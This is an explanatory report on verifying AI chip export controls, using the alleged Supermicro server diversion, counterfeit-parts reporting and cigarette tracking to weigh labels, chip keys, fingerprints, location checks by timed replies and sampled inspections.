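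Some contractors still feared lawsuits despite the new protection, especially if a part they had reported proved genuine. Anonymous reporting seems to help. Over roughly the same period, ERAI's members reported more than 4,000 suspect parts, over seven times GIDEP's total, and ERAI and agency officials largely credited members' anonymity. However, ERAI covers commercial buyers as well as defence ones, and GAO did not check its data. In late 2010, GIDEP had tried letting firms report without naming the supplier. Reports rose for a while, but other contractors found them hard to act on without the supplier's name.

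It is unclear whether the law worked. Reports to GIDEP fell after the requirement took effect, but ERAI's *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends* had already noted a decline while the regulations were pending, despite the protection from lawsuits. Officials and contractors told GAO that they were finding fewer fakes because they had become stricter about their suppliers, and that earlier publicity in Congress had prompted a one-off search of old stock. They may be right, but firms could also have been looking less or reporting less. Nobody compared the contractors covered by the law with a similar group that it did not cover.

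More recent totals are just as hard to interpret. ERAI counted 786 suspect counterfeit and nonconforming parts across the industry in 2023. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* puts the 2024 figure at 1,055, the highest since 2015, and ERAI says the total fell in 2025. According to ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, a batch of fake fan assemblies reported by the US government made "Other" the largest category in 2024. One reporter can change the pattern for a whole year, so the figures reflect who reports as much as how many fakes there are.

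Even the manufacturers whose names appear on the fakes often do little. Campbell examined trademark cases from 2009 to 2022 and found that makers of electronic parts almost never sued counterfeiters. The reasons she gives include cost, weak evidence, sellers beyond the reach of US courts, and fear that a lawsuit would damage the brand. Manufacturers preferred to advise customers to buy from authorised distributors, which protects the customers who follow that advice.

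### Buyers who know

A careless buyer would still prefer a genuine part, while a complicit buyer is content with a fake or illicit one. The economists Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro treated these cases separately in two 1988 papers.

In *Counterfeit-Product Trade*, buyers cannot tell a fake from a genuine product when they buy it. Honest manufacturers invest in quality because a good reputation lets them charge more, and counterfeiters exploit that reputation. Deceived buyers lose, so they would welcome a reliable way to check what they are buying. The counterfeit-parts rules are meant for this situation.

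In *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods*, buyers know what they are getting. A luxury handbag gives its owner both quality and prestige, and a fake lets someone have the prestige without paying for the quality. A simple version of the buyer's choice is that, if both bags impress other people equally, he prefers the fake when

*g* − *f* > *Q*,

where *g* and *f* are the prices of the genuine bag and the fake, and *Q* is what the better quality is worth to him. If the genuine bag costs $2,000, the fake costs $100 and the quality is worth $500, he saves $1,900 by giving up $500. The loss falls on owners of the genuine bag, whose label means less as more people carry it, and on the brand. Grossman and Shapiro therefore found the overall effect of stricter enforcement hard to judge, because some of the buyers it stops were better off with the fake.

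A better label does not help a buyer who already knows the bag is fake. If his friends could scan the bag, he would lose the prestige he paid for, so he wants a mark that nobody can check.

In *Trends in Trade in Counterfeit and Pirated Goods* (2019), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) distinguish markets where buyers are deceived from markets where they know the goods are fake. They infer this from prices, because someone who pays close to the full price probably thinks the product is real, while someone who pays a small fraction of it probably does not. The share of buyers who are deceived varies widely between products. The inference can be wrong, since some buyers believe a very cheap product is real and others knowingly pay a high price for a fake.

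In the EUIPO's 2023 survey, *European Citizens and Intellectual Property*, 13% of Europeans said they had deliberately bought a fake in the previous year, as did 26% of those aged 15 to 24. People may under-report something they know is wrong, and the survey counts people rather than purchases. Even so, people who knowingly buy fakes are common in consumer markets.

These figures don't carry over to aircraft parts. A fake memory chip inside a sequencer gives its buyer no prestige to make up for poor quality. The nearest equivalent to a complicit buyer in defence supply is an agent who suspects that a bargain is too good to be true and decides not to ask. He gains from the low price while somebody else bears the risk, but he doesn't want the chip to be fake.

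### Untaxed cigarettes

Smugglers' customers are a closer match for buyers of diverted AI chips, because they often want a genuine product that has escaped a legal control. Suppose a pack of cigarettes carries $5 of tax and a smuggler sells it untaxed for $3 less. The smoker saves $3 and the smuggler keeps up to the other $2. Both lose if an inspector finds out, and the smoker has no reason to look for a tax stamp, except perhaps to confirm that the pack is untaxed.

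Kurti, von Lampe and Thompkins (2013), in *The illegal cigarette market in a socioeconomically deprived inner-city area*, measured this by collecting discarded packs from the streets of the South Bronx in New York and checking their tax stamps, rather than by asking smokers. About 76% of the packs had avoided the combined city and state tax, and only about 20% carried the stamp showing that both had been paid. This shows that a mark can be present and legible but not matter to most buyers, though one poor district is not typical of the whole country.

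The stamp is there for the inspector. Tracking systems also put a unique code on each pack and record its movements from the factory to the retailer. An international treaty on illicit tobacco, in force since 2018, requires its members to set up such systems and forbids them to leave the job to the tobacco industry. Governments had learned that manufacturers could profit from cigarettes that ended up with smugglers. The schemes need cooperation from licensed manufacturers, wholesalers and shops, which can lose their licences, but not from smokers.

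The results have been mixed. The World Bank's *Confronting Illicit Tobacco Trade* (2019) describes Kenya as a success. The country combined secure stamps and tracking with more active enforcement, and the illicit share of its cigarette market fell from about 15% to about 5%. Because Kenya did several things at once, it is uncertain how much tracking alone contributed.

Brazil began electronic monitoring of its cigarette factories in the late 2000s. Yet *Estimating the size of illicit tobacco consumption in Brazil* (Iglesias et al., 2017) found, using national surveys of smokers, that the illicit share of consumption rose from about 17% in 2008 to about 31% in 2013. Much of the illicit supply was cheap cigarettes from Paraguay, which had never passed through a monitored factory, and tax rises had widened the price gap. Monitoring could help Brazil see what its own manufacturers produced, but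 it could not make smokers prefer taxed cigarettes to cheaper illicit ones.

Applying this comparison to AI chips is an imperfect inference. Nobody can easily set up a factory for advanced AI chips across a border, so the gap that Brazil faced is smaller for chips. But an inspector can buy a pack of cigarettes in any of thousands of shops or pick one up off the pavement, while a diverted chip may stay in a locked building for as long as it is used.

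### Where cooperation comes from

Purchasers cooperate to some extent without any law requiring it. Anyone who relies on a part wants it to work, and at least three of the seven contractors GAO interviewed had systems for catching fakes before DoD required them. ERAI's members also pay to take part in a database that no regulation created.

The law creates much of the rest of this shared interest, especially where the person choosing the part is not the one who depends on it. Rules about cost recovery affect how hard a contractor looks for counterfeits, and rules about liability and reporting affect whether it discloses what it finds. The defence evidence suggests that these rules work imperfectly even on organisations that don't want to be deceived. Regulators partly have to create the "cooperative purchaser", so the contrast with AI chip holders is less sharp than a comparison of honest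 buyers with smugglers would suggest.

But a careless purchaser and an evading holder need different remedies. Making the purchaser bear more of the loss gives it a reason to want an accurate test, at least until it has delivered the fake. A larger penalty can also give a diverter a reason to hide better, as in the earlier model. The cigarette schemes routinely deal with unwilling customers, and they rely on people other than the smoker.

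## Whether a holder can move or forge a chip's identity

An inspector can read the tax stamp on a discarded cigarette pack without the smoker's help, and has little reason to think the smoker has swapped the stamp. An inspector of AI chips has to be more suspicious, because the holder has the chip, its box and its labels, and may have had months to tamper with them unobserved.

A counterfeit part has to work at least for a while, because the buyer will eventually install it, and its markings have to fit the real manufacturer's codes. A holder who has sent his chips abroad only needs substitutes that pass for them during an inspection. The substitutes don't have to work, because nobody will use them, and he doesn't have to invent serial numbers, because he has the paperwork for the real chips.

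A purchaser wants to know only whether an H100 is genuine, but an inspector wants to know whether it is the one that the manufacturer sold to this holder. A genuine mark attached to the wrong object can therefore satisfy the purchaser and still mislead the inspector.

### The Supermicro case

The fullest official account of such a substitution is *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a US Department of Justice press release about an indictment unsealed in Manhattan in March 2026. Of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The release does not name the manufacturer, but Liaw co-founded Supermicro.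 Prosecutors say in a footnote to a parallel release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, that all the facts they describe are allegations.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. It became one of the manufacturer's 15 largest customers (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Company-1 through its own facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

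The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought. The US Department of Justice does not say how much of that reached China, but it says at least $510 million worth was diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

To account for the missing servers, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummies, non-working physical replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants staged some of them at a warehouse Company-1 had rented, for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared them by unboxing them, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty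 in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this staging to December 2025 and reports that Sun allegedly also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

Accounts differ on where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that workers took the serial numbers off the real servers and put them on the dummies. The US Department of Justice describes stickers being removed and attached, but does not say that they came from genuine equipment. The real servers had allegedly left for China before the inspection, so if Tom's Hardware is right, somebody had probably kept the stickers from those servers. The dummies may also have carried one set of numbers for the August audit and needed another for the Commerce Department.

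Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States, conspiring to defraud the government, and obstructing justice. A court is due to sentence him in September 2027. His plea settles his guilt on those counts but doesn't prove every detail in the indictment, and the press reports of it don't quote him on the dummies or the stickers.

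The plea also proves nothing against the other defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board. Tom's Hardware gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was postponed to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive has called it a victim, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating Supermicro and had received only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive.

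### What the checks examined

Supermicro had to approve the orders before any servers left the factory. That check relied on documents naming Company-1 as the end user and on the honesty of the people who supplied them, who allegedly included a member of Supermicro's board.

A review of paperwork can miss this kind of fraud. Gerut reports that in late 2024, after Supermicro's auditor resigned, a board member led an investigation of 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, although the alleged scheme was under way by then. The 11 transactions may have been unrelated to Company-1.

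The warehouse auditors inspected physical objects, which should have been a stronger check. The Justice Department does not describe what they did, but a non-working replica can pass only an inspection of appearance, quantity and serial numbers. Such an inspection is reliable only if each serial number belongs to the object it is attached to. An auditor who tried to turn on one of the replicas would have discovered that it did not work.

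Company-1's claim that the servers were in storage made that omission look reasonable. Nobody expects a boxed server to be running, and starting one means unpacking a heavy machine and supplying enough power and cooling. Auditors could still have insisted on testing a few. If Company-1 had claimed to be running the servers in a data centre, it would have been harder to explain why none of them worked.

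It is uncertain how well the dummies worked. The US Department of Justice calls the second staging an attempt to pass the Commerce Department's inspection, but does not say whether the staging fooled the officer. David Rybicki, a lawyer who commented on the case for Gerut, said the company's compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme.

Smugglers can also use labels to give genuine chips a false identity. Prosecutors in Texas allege that Fanyue Gong hired workers to replace the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that an undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and that federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. The charges against Gong were allegations in a criminal complaint, according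 to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

An inspector who trusts labels might record a dummy in a warehouse as a genuine server, or let a genuine chip through a port because it is labeled as something else.

### Four carriers of identity

A label, a number engraved on a chip, a secret key stored inside it, or a physical fingerprint can carry its identity from the factory to the inspection. A physical fingerprint is a measurable pattern that arises from tiny differences between chips of the same design.

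| Carrier | What a good reading proves | Who must cooperate to read it | Can it be separated from the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Somebody attached this label to this object | Whoever has the object, who must show it | Yes, with a hair dryer |
| Engraved number | Somebody engraved this number on this object | Whoever has the object, who must show it and perhaps open the server | The engraving is hard to move, but anyone can copy the number onto another object |
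| Secret key | Whatever answered has access to this chip's key | The holder, who must run the chip and pass on the messages, and the manufacturer, which must vouch for the key | Not by design, but a key that leaked could answer from elsewhere |
| Physical fingerprint | The chip behaves like the one somebody measured earlier | The holder, who must run the test, and whoever took and kept the earlier measurement | Not removable; how well a forger could imitate it is an open question |

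An engraved number protects an honest buyer quite well, because a thief or dishonest seller has to grind it off and engrave another, which a careful buyer may notice. But an evading holder can leave the real chip unaltered and engrave its number on a replica. The factory ID that a foundry writes into the silicon (the basis of the production records described earlier) is harder to alter, but it isn't secret. An inspector who reads it through equipment supplied by the holder is relying on that equipment to report the chip's real ID.

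A secret key is better because the chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposals for governing AI through hardware, notes that Nvidia already bases the H100's security on keys fused onto the chip during manufacture. The Supermicro dummies could not have answered a message that required such a key. However, someone who physically holds a chip may be able to extract its keys, and any device with those keys could answer for the chip.

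The two electronic checks need more from the holder than a label does. Reading a label takes a torch and a few seconds, while checking the key requires the chip to be installed and powered, and software to pass on the inspector's message. A holder can blame a failed check on a broken fan or a network fault, but he can't do that if the box is empty. The electronic checks are also less useful for chips in storage, where Company-1 claimed to have its servers.

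The carriers work better together. Suppose an inspector opens a server, compares the engraved number with the registry, starts the machine and asks the chip to sign a message. A holder who wants to pass off another machine as the registered one now needs both the right number and the key. But the two readings have to come from the same chip. If the inspector reads the number in one server while a chip in the next room signs the message, both readings can be accurate and the inspector can still wrongly conclude that they came from one chip.

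### Fingerprints in place of keys

As noted earlier, a holder who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. To address this weakness, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the GPU by its hardware fingerprint during the location check, so that the result would no longer depend on keeping a stored key secret.

They also built a proof of concept that recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in "small-scale tests". Their abstract does not give the number of GPUs. "Up to" suggests that accuracy was lower in some conditions.

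The missing number matters because a perfect score on a few chips is weak evidence. If a method identifies each of 20 GPUs correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 correct results in a row to bring that limit down to 1%. (These figures are illustrations of the statistics, not of the study's sample.)

A large registry would make the task harder, as two further examples show:

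- Customs officers seize a chip with no readable number and compare its fingerprint with a million others. If two different chips look alike once in 100,000 comparisons, they can expect about ten false matches. Confirming a chip that already claims a particular identity is easier, because it needs only one comparison.
- A test wrongly rejects 1% of genuine chips, perhaps because they have aged or are running hot. In a check of 100,000 honestly held chips, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

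The reported accuracy is for recognising chips, and the abstract gives no result for deliberate attempts to imitate another chip's fingerprint. A purchaser might not need such a result, since few counterfeiters would go to that trouble to sell a single card, but an inspector does because a holder with thousands of missing chips has far more to gain.

Fingerprints also pose a practical problem because someone has to measure each chip while its identity is beyond doubt. The manufacturer could do this before sale. For chips already in the field, the inspector would have to take the first measurement on the holder's premises, and a holder who had already swapped a chip would get the substitute's fingerprint registered as the original's. Ansari considers circuits designed to produce such a fingerprint a possible way to identify chips in a registry, but adds that their security and feasibility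 need more research.

### Resisting interference and revealing it

Engineers can protect a key or an engraved number in two ways. Tamper resistance makes interference difficult. Tamper evidence, which CNAS suggested as a next step, only reveals interference, as the broken ring on a medicine bottle does. In some designs, a chip that detects an intrusion also erases its secrets or permanently disables itself.

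Tamper evidence is cheap and works well for a buyer, who looks at the seal before using the contents. It helps an inspector only if the holder presents the right object, and if the chips are in China, the inspector won't see their broken seals. A seal could still have exposed the Supermicro dummies if the manufacturer had attached it to the real servers and nobody could copy it or remove it intact. Inspectors can also add their own marks. If the August auditors had put a discreet mark on a few of the machines they saw and shared their notes with the Commerce Department, the department could have recognised those machines months later under different serial numbers.

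How strong does the protection have to be? Ansari argues that the answer depends on the adversary, and that asking whether a chip is "tamper-proof" is too crude. The proposal distinguishes three types:

| Adversary | What it can realistically do | Strength required |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Exploit weak software or badly designed licence checks | Getting around the control must cost more than complying; current techniques could in principle achieve this |
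| Well-funded non-state group in a country that tolerates it | Also tamper physically with selected chips | Getting around the control must cost more than complying |
| National government with specialist laboratories | Defeat the protection on individual chips, or compromise the supply chain | Interference must leave evidence that somebody can later find |

Ansari's model for the last row is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material. The agency tries to ensure that a cheating government will probably leave traces, rather than to make diversion physically impossible.

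CNAS's three settings, described earlier, depend on how openly the adversary acts, whereas these types depend mainly on its resources. The Supermicro case shows that openness and resources don't always go together. People who could move servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars in a few weeks could presumably have paid for a technical attack, but they allegedly needed only a hair dryer. A scheme designed against well-funded groups still has to stop cheap tricks, because adversaries of every type will try those first.

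The economic part of the argument rests on the cost per chip. Suppose a smuggler gains *g* on each diverted chip, and that defeating its protection costs *K* once to develop the method and then *m* for every chip. Leaving the risk of punishment aside, diverting *n* chips pays when

*n* × (*g* − *m*) > *K*.

If a smuggler gains $20,000 a chip, as in the earlier example, a method that costs $5 million to develop and $1,000 a chip to use pays for itself after 264 chips and nets him $33 million on 2,000. If the method costs $25,000 a chip to use, he loses money however many chips he diverts. Ansari uses the same reasoning to judge that even a government could not plausibly afford to tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. Moving a sticker, by contrast, requires only a hair dryer and a few minutes' work per chip.

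Comparing the cost of defeating a protection with the cost of complying makes sense for a firm that has a lawful alternative, such as paying for a licence. A Chinese developer who cannot legally buy the best chips has no such alternative. The protection would deter him only if defeating it cost more than the chip is worth to him, and that value may be far more than the smuggler's margin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives no estimates of these costs. Its tiers are reasoned judgements based on published work, and nobody has tested them in a laboratory.

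Evidence of tampering also deters only an adversary who cares about being found out, and the people behind a disposable shell company may not care.

### How far today's chips fall short

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the hardware. Their working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, draws on published work and 18 expert interviews, and had not gone through formal peer review. They ask how governments could verify each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, even if one government is determined to cheat.

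Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, one of which relies on security features built into AI chips. They conclude that this layer poses unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and that insecure chips might have to be replaced. Two more layers use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. They expect that a cheater could get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These could start sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

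Ansari's claim that protection need not be absolute is compatible with much of this, because a regulator could accept it and still find that the chips on sale are not secure enough. Ansari addresses how much protection is needed, while Baker and colleagues assess how far current hardware is from providing enough. Ansari also lists attestation that could withstand a government with physical access among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate that, after the development time of up to four years mentioned earlier, it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

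Untrusted suppliers are a more serious problem for the economic argument. A weakness planted during design or manufacture may affect every chip in a production run, which would reduce *m* to almost nothing. Ansari acknowledges this, and considers it a greater threat from governments than tampering with chips one by one. A high cost per chip therefore protects an inspector only if he can trust the people who designed and made the chips. In a treaty between rivals, China might be the government most worried about this, since American firms design most of the chips.

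Baker and colleagues think the obstacles they identified could be overcome in the long run, and they outline a plausible solution to each. They call for investment, pilot programmes and red teaming, in which testers try to break a design. Such trials would provide the evidence that both works lack. Until somebody publishes the results, "too expensive to defeat" and "severely insecure" are both expert opinions.

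### Guarding the building

Another option is to rely less on the chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from AI), makes physical security a precondition for everything else. Seals, fingerprints and signing keys may add protection, but none is ever the only defence. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a device, and accepts that this may never be possible.

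The design is for a treaty between rival governments, such as the United States and China. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the outside of a data centre, who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch. Inspectors would periodically check a random sample of the equipment, including any seals. The design mainly aims to verify what the chips compute, but the same monitoring would make it hard to carry a chip out. An inspector who counted the chips once and has watched the doors ever since has less need to prove each chip's identity.

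In the Supermicro case, warehouse cameras recorded the alleged relabelling that the stickers were supposed to hide. The prosecutors do not say in their releases who operated the cameras or when investigators got the footage. Investigators may have got it only after the inspection, but it became evidence against a person in a way that a mismatched serial number would not have.

Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, who wants to cheat without being caught. He has to get past every layer of protection each time, because the inspector needs to catch him only once. Whether cheating is worthwhile for him then depends on the same inequality as for the broker earlier. An adversary who doesn't mind being caught can drive the chips away even if cameras record it.

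Cankaya points out that a mismatch in a technical check doesn't reveal its cause, which might be cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray. A cheater can pass off his cheating as malfunction if the inspector excuses every mismatch, but the agreement will collapse under false accusations if every mismatch is treated as a violation. The parties would need to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate the rest. The 1,000 false alarms in the fingerprint example would need such a procedure.

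Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft and invites experts to find its mistakes, so its judgements on physical security are informed but untested opinions. The paper also assumes that both governments have agreed to let the guards in. Company-1's warehouse, however, was rented space in Southeast Asia, supposedly holding a private customer's boxed servers. Nvidia or Supermicro could make permanent cameras a condition of sale, but somebody would have to pay for them at every such site, and a customer might object for legitimate commercial reasons.

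## Whether an inspector can find chips that are missing or silent

Guards and cameras can watch only the sites an inspector knows about. A contractor that doubts a part in its storeroom can send it to a laboratory, but an inspector of AI chips may have to look for a chip that its holder has sent abroad, switched off or never declared. The inspector can query chips remotely, visit a sample of the places where they should be, or look for signs of unlisted chips.

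### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes a network of "landmark" servers, placed in data centres around the world, that exchange messages with the chips. A check could run as follows:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
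2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and verifies the signature as in attestation.
4. The inspector converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.

If the round trip takes a time *t* and signals travel at a speed *v*, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

The division by two accounts for the message travelling out and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. A radio or laser link through the air can get close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. The larger limit is safer if the holder might have such a link.

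Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the strait in Johor. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds rules it out at either speed. The chip could still be in Sumatra instead of Johor. But officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and that may be all they need for export enforcement.

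Location is harder to verify near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 150 km from the border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied within one millisecond, about the time light takes to reach the border and return. Network equipment and signing the reply could easily take longer than that.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timed replies. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a typical accuracy of 3 to 100 metres for GPS and 10 to 1,000 km for timed replies. But an attacker can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, and real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. IAPS therefore prefers timed replies, and estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 landmark servers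 could give good accuracy worldwide.

### Delays, shortcuts and stolen keys

A holder can slow down a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. If the true distance is *D* and he adds a delay *a*, the round trip takes at least 2*D*/*v* + *a*. The limit that the inspector calculates is then at least

*D* + *v* × *a* / 2.

Adding 10 milliseconds to a reply increases the chip's maximum possible distance by 1,000 km at the speed of light in fibre. With enough delay, a reply from Shenzhen could be consistent with a chip in Brazil, but it could never show that the chip is near Singapore. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also notes that attackers can only add delay. A reply slow enough to have come from anywhere on Earth would give an inspector a reason to ask questions.

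This protection depends on the inspector assuming the highest speed the holder could achieve. IAPS warns that a holder could get a faster reply than the inspector expects by using dark fibre, which is spare cable free of other traffic. On a direct line of this kind, a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,000 km away. Real internet traffic is slower because it takes detours and waits in queues. If the inspector assumed a typical speed of, say, 130,000 km per second, they would calculate a maximum distance of only 650 km.

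The holder can exploit a similar weakness if the inspector subtracts the time the chip needs to sign the message. If the inspector allows two milliseconds for signing and the holder finds a way to do it in one, the chip can be 100 km farther away than the inspector calculates.

The random number stops the holder from preparing a reply in advance, but another device could still answer if it had the chip's key. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that extracting the key would take highly specialised tools. But a holder who managed it could load the key onto a cheap server in Johor and run the chip in Shenzhen. The server would answer with a valid signature, and quickly, since the delay depends on the distance to the key rather than to the chip. Without the key, the server would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen, about 2,600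 km from Singapore, and wait at least 17 milliseconds for the answer.

### What silence can prove

A chip cannot respond to the server if it is in a sealed box, has failed, has lost its network connection, or is in a data centre that its operator keeps off the internet for security. A chip in Shenzhen whose holder blocks the server's messages does not respond either, and these cases look the same from the outside.

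IAPS compares location checks with the registers that mobile networks use to reject stolen phones. A thief gains little by keeping a phone silent, because it has to identify itself to a network before it can make a call. Silence is a bigger problem with chips, because a GPU can train a model for months inside a private data centre without contacting anyone outside.

If 100 of 10,000 declared chips have been diverted and gone silent, and 5% of the other 9,900 are also silent on a given day, 595 chips are silent in total. About 17% of those have been diverted, compared with 1% of all the chips. Silence is therefore a good reason to ask the holder about a chip, even though about five in six silent chips have not been diverted.

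Waiting improves the odds that a silent chip is a diverted one. If only 0.5% of the honestly held chips stay silent for a whole month, there will be about 50 of them alongside the 100 diverted chips, so about two-thirds of the silent chips will be diverted ones. But waiting also gives the diverter a month to move them.

One reason to treat silence as a breach is that a diverter could otherwise evade the rules by blocking the chip's messages. Another is that the holder is best placed to explain what happened. The counterfeit rules put a similar burden on contractors, who must test an untraceable part before using it. A missing record doesn't prove fraud in either case.

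The harm depends on what happens to the 495 honest chips under the rule. IAPS lists several possible responses to a chip whose location nobody can verify, including investigating, slowing the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explains, and disabling it. An unnecessary phone call would be a nuisance to an honest operator, but if the regulator disabled every silent chip, an honest operator with a broken router could lose its data centre.

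False alarms also come in clusters. One cut cable can silence thousands of chips, and a change in internet routing can make a whole building seem to have moved. IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips instead of following each one, which would let them raise such an event with the operator as a single question.

A more tolerable rule would treat a chip's silence as a breach only if the operator hadn't explained it. Operators would give notice of storage, repairs or offline use, and accept a visit in place of the signal. The CAIS Action Fund offers on-site audits as the option for data centres with no outside connection. But diverters can claim that their chips are in storage, as the company in the Supermicro case allegedly did with its dummies, so inspectors have to open the boxes and start some of the machines.

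### Checking a sample

An inspector who visits in person can check a random sample, as in the CNAS plan. Suppose the 100 missing chips leave gaps at the places where the holders declared them. If he asks to see 300 of the 10,000, picked at random, the chance that he finds no gap is about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

He therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Now suppose the holder has put a dummy in each gap, and a dummy passes the check 90% of the time. Only one missing chip in ten would now give itself away, so the chance that any one check exposes a gap falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of finding anything in 300 checks is

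1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The inspector needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. Starting up each machine might cost less overall, because if a dummy then passed only 10% of the time, about 330 checks would be enough.

The figure of 3,000 also depends on each dummy passing or failing independently. Thousands of similar dummies, inspected by the same people in the same way, are more likely to pass or fail together. If there is a 90% chance that the inspector's method cannot detect this type of dummy, his chance of success cannot exceed 10%, even if he examines all 10,000 machines.

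Where he looks matters as much. The 10,000 chips might be spread over 100 sites with 100 chips each, and all the missing ones might belong at one site. An inspector could save on travel by making all 300 checks at three sites, but he would have only a 3% chance of picking the right site. Checking 300 chips chosen from the whole list could mean visiting nearly every site. Signals avoid this expense because a server can query a chip at each site without anyone travelling.

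The holder must not learn the inspector's sample in advance. With a few weeks' notice, a holder could move one set of genuine machines from site to site to fill the gaps at each, unless the inspector checks each machine's identity in a way that holders cannot fake.

### Chips on nobody's list

All of these calculations start from a list of declared chips. A chip that was never listed won't appear in any sample drawn from the list, and no landmark server will flag it for failing to respond. Older chips are the obvious example, because manufacturers sold many of them before anyone proposed a registry. Some have since passed through several owners, and others are already in China.

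Nobody knows how large this group is, since the smuggling estimates described earlier depend on a guess about how much diversion goes undetected.

Undeclared chips leave traces. C4ADS (2026) followed restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. This method works only if there is a record of the purchase, the shipment or the company behind it.

Chips in use can also leave traces online. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that the security firm Lava searched for monitoring tools that operators had left open to the internet. In October 2026 Lava said it had found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 B300s, a recent model whose export to China is tightly restricted. The tools revealed each GPU's model and a unique identifier, which an investigator with access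 to the manufacturer's records might be able to match to a sale.

Lava warned that internet addresses do not prove where hardware is, because a proxy can make traffic seem to come from China when the hardware is elsewhere. It also warned that its finding did not establish a violation. Holders who read the report can also close the opening by putting a password on the tool.

A newer method uses the finished AI model to identify the type of chip it was trained on. Developers begin training by filling a model with pseudorandom numbers, and the way a GPU lays these out depends on how many computing blocks it has. According to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, the US researcher Will Depue found that some of this pattern survives training. He exactly reproduced 445 rows of the initial values of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a B300, while the older H100 gave a different result.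 He linked six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States restricts. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the results matched in every case.

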